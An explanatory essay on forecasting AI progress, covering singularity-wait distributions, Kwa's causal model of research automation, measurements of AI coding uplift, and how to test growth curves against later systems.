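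The average wait is infinite in two rows, although the singularity is certain in both. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* for a version of the growth law in which improvements arrive at random moments. If the prior gives positive density to values of b arbitrarily close to zero, the chance of waiting longer than t shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the average to be finite. In an illustration that they stress is not a forecast, they took a published 90 per cent interval for λ/β, the ratio of the return on research effort to the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Given a ratio above one, which a singularity requires, the median wait was 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten.

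For this reason, a forecaster should report a median or a set of probabilities, not an average date. How the prior treats b = 0 also matters. A smooth prior gives zero probability to an exact exponential, because b = 0 is a single point in a continuous range. Economists call the exponential a "knife-edge" for the same reason.

Ord replies that the knife-edge comes from assuming a power law. Growth could instead follow dA/dt = k·A·log(A), where A is the capability of AI systems. The proportional growth rate, k·log(A), then rises more slowly than any positive power of A, and the solution is a double exponential that stays finite at every date. Ord finds this form plausible when the A and log(A) factors have different sources. No value of the shape parameter b reproduces it, so a prior on b, however wide, leaves out uncertainty about which family of curves is right.

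### Kwa's model of causes

The timelines model that Kwa published through METR in February 2026 does not extend a curve through past horizons. It calculates progress from research staff, computing power and the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so the shape of growth is a result of the calculation. Kwa based it on the AI Futures Model but cut the number of parameters from 33 to 8. It consists of two equations:

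dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v·(log(C·S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to extra labour and compute, and β measures how fast improvements get harder to find. The share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do is f. It follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, C·S, and reaches one half when effective compute equals E. The parameter v sets how quickly capability gains turn into automation.

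The two equations form a loop. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so when f is one half, each remaining task gets twice as many people. Research then goes faster, which raises S and, in turn, f.

Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses. He assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and f was between 0.25 and 0.5. He also assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, while research staff double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10 per cent a year. He puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so effective compute must rise between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to take automation from 50 to 73 per cent.

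A rough calculation with middle values gives a date close to Kwa's. Effective compute grows 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year, so with 1/v at 2.85, the logarithm of the odds f/(1 − f) rises by 0.90 a year. At that rate, automation takes 5.7 years to rise from 37.5 to 99 per cent, which it reaches in September 2031. The full simulation, in which the inputs slow down after 2029, has a median of 2032. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, slower automation and a higher β delay the date most.

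### Which curves the model still assumes

Kwa chose to exclude superexponential growth as a conservative assumption, and the equations show how his ranges do it. When f is close to 1, the factor 1/(1 − f) is roughly (C·S/E)^v. Putting this into the first equation makes dS/dt proportional to S^(1 + α·v − β), which is the growth law again with

b = α·v − β

In Kwa's ranges, α is at most 0.35, v is at most 0.67 and β is at least 0.3. The product α·v is therefore at most about 0.23, and b is negative in every simulation. This means software can keep accelerating only if staff and computing power grow fast enough. With an α of 0.7, the same equations could give a b of +0.17 and hyperbolic growth. Modelling the causes still requires guesses about labour, automation and difficulty, but people can at least study these separately instead of guessing the curvature directly.

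Adding a causal mechanism to a model can also change the type of curve. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay before new AI systems join the research workforce removes the singularity, a version of Ord's point about minimum round lengths. With a three-month delay and λ/β at 1.386, the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months, so growth is doubly exponential instead of hyperbolic. Kwa's equations don't include such a delay.

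His logistic curve for automation is also a choice. He calls it the simplest way to turn any number into a share between 0 and 1, and thinks it is reasonable to assume that each step in capability automates a constant fraction of the remaining work. The next table compares it with another common S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal distribution. Both start from 37.5 per cent with the same slope.

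| Years from start | Logistic | Cumulative normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 59.6% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| 3 | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| 4 | 95.6% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 99.3% |

For the first two years the curves are nearly identical, and no survey of programmers could tell them apart. By year five, humans do 0.7 per cent of the work on the normal curve and 1.8 per cent on the other, which means speed-ups of 145 and 55 times. The normal curve reaches 99 per cent automation almost a year earlier. A reader who experimented with Kwa's model found that adding bottlenecks delayed the result by perhaps two years, while the shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute seemed to drive much of the result. Kwa agreed that the shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

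### Is uplift easier to measure than curvature?

Kwa left time horizons out of his model because he thinks rough estimates of uplift give much narrower forecasts. One of the AI Futures Model's developers doubted this because he saw very little evidence about present uplift or the trend it follows. He also thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99 per cent automation before 2040. Kwa accepted that his overall view was less certain than the model's output, but thought nobody should widen a model's intervals artificially to match. Another reader objected that removing an uncertain parameter does not improve a model if the uncertainty is real.

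Kwa's best argument concerns the slope. Suppose that automation was at most 20 per cent at the start of 2025 and 37.5 per cent a year later. The log odds then rose by at least 0.88 in a year, and at that pace automation reaches 95 per cent in less than four more years. But the calculation is very sensitive to the earlier figure, which nobody measured at the time. If it was 30 per cent, reaching 95 per cent takes about ten more years, and if it was 10 per cent, about two.

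Later attempts show how hard uplift is to measure. Kwa (July 2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model implies that each now produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. This estimate barely depends on how well coding can substitute for other work, but it is more sensitive to whether AI writes longer code for the same function. Assuming AI writes 1.83 times as many lines, Kwa's more detailed version of the model gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. His central estimate was about 2.5, and others at METR disagreed with him.

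Self-reports give much larger numbers. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But in METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

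These figures describe different quantities. The AI Futures Model's 1.8 means that AI helps as much as having 1.8 times as many engineers, which in the model is a speed-up of √1.8, or about 1.3, because extra people partly get in each other's way. Uplift's definition is closer to the event people want to forecast, but so far its measurements are no more precise than those of the time horizon. The developer and Kwa agreed only that uplift might plausibly be the better input by the end of 2026.

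### Forecasting only a few doublings ahead

Forecasters can also end the forecast before the curves diverge. The table shows how long each of four curves takes for further doublings after rising from 1 hour to 32 hours in 20 months.

| Curve | One doubling (64 hours) | Three doublings (256 hours) | Seven doublings (4,096 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 2.9 months | 7.8 months | 15 months |
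| Constant doubling time | 4.0 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 4.2 months | 13 months | Never |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 5.3 months | 17 months | 50 months |

The fastest and slowest curves reach the next doubling 2.4 months apart. METR's typical error of a factor of two in either direction equals four months of progress at this pace, so the shape of the curve matters less than the error in the latest reading. Three doublings ahead, the spread is almost 10 months, and the shape matters more than that error. The fastest curve reaches the seventh doubling in 15 months, and the slowest never reaches it.

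The limit should therefore be set in doublings, not years. A one-month horizon is 3.3 doublings from Claude Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours, and the curves are already diverging there. A ten-year horizon is more than ten doublings away, where the choice of curve determines the forecast.

Short forecasts can also fail, as METR's long-run trend did for Claude Opus 4.5, because the growth rate may already have changed. Forecasters can reduce this risk by refitting after every new system, but they then give up any claim about the long run. The more serious weakness is that the events people most want to date, such as the automated coder, may lie far outside the safe range. The move from horizons to coding uplift is partly a way around this problem, since Kokotajlo's estimate leaves only 4.2 doublings to go.

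### Testing a curve on later systems

A test on later systems is fair only if the forecaster sets its rules before the results arrive. The false hyperbola of 2025 and the logistic plateau of 2026 both came out ahead in comparisons that used one error measure to fit a curve and another to score it. For time horizons, the sensible choice is squared error in doublings for every curve. For forecasts with probabilities, it is a proper scoring rule, under which nobody can expect a better score by stating a probability they do not believe. Fithian and Nguyen used such rules to compare success curves on tasks left out of the fit. To compare growth curves, the forecaster has to leave out the newest systems instead, because growth curves are used to forecast later dates.

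Fixing the parameters in advance makes the test much sharper. Suppose two forecasters write down their curves at month 20. One uses a constant four-month doubling time, and the other makes each doubling 10 per cent shorter than the last. Suppose also that a new measurement has a typical error of half a doubling.

| Month of the new reading | Exponential | Accelerating curve | How much more probable a reading on the accelerating curve is under that curve |
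|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 64 hours | 85 hours | 1.4 times |
| 28 | 128 hours | 271 hours | 10 times |
| 32 | 256 hours | 1,100 hours | 7,000 times |

Eight months are enough for useful evidence. The evidence is weaker if the first forecaster may refit, because an exponential with a doubling time of 3.5 months also gives 271 hours in month 28, although it overshoots earlier readings. If a fixed forecast fails, that is evidence only against its combination of shape and doubling time, because an exponential with a better doubling time might have passed. A fair record therefore includes a range for the doubling time as well as the curve.

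The forecaster also has to specify which systems and task suite the forecast covers. METR measures some systems late and skips others, and scoring only the record-setters would favour curves that predict faster growth. A forecast made on one version of METR's tasks needs a rule for converting it to the next version.

The measured quantity must also match the quantity being forecast. The slow growth that Naam found inside OpenAI is a serious objection to using METR's trend or the AI 2027 curve to forecast real research work. It does not refute exponential growth in METR's own measure, because METR fitted its trend to benchmark tasks that a program can score.

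The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* by comparing the speed of real events with the scenario's. In August 2026 it estimated that events had moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast, depending on the measures and how it combined them. At 75 per cent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028. Forecasters rarely return to a detailed published path as the project has done, but the comparison tests speed more than the shape of the curve. The project has also changed parts of its grading method, dropping old predictions from the calculation and lowering its estimate of how much AI was already helping research when the scenario began.

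Their newer forecasts apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is a reasonable thing to forecast, but if companies slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged, an automated coder that arrives later than forecast will not show that the curve was wrong. Testing the curve would also require judging how much of the delay was deliberate.

Even an ideal observer needs a long series. Li and colleagues consider someone who sees the exact time of every improvement and knows both the starting rate and the amount of acceleration to look for. To keep the chance of each kind of error at 5 per cent, the observer needs approximately

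n = 3.19 · ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements, where ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of their arrival rate from one to the next. If each improvement is a full doubling and each doubling tends to take 10 per cent less time than the last, ℓ is 0.105 and n is about 14. By then only 23 per cent of the expected time to the singularity remains. If capability rises in steps of 10 per cent, the randomness averages out sooner. The observer needs about 54 steps, or 7.4 doublings, with 46 per cent of the time remaining. When the acceleration may be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of observations is enough.

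New data can also make a forecast wider. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of measurements should reduce its uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive. The project replied that it should on average, but that results pointing to a later date might increase the uncertainty. Computing power and research staff grow more slowly later on, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed covers more years.
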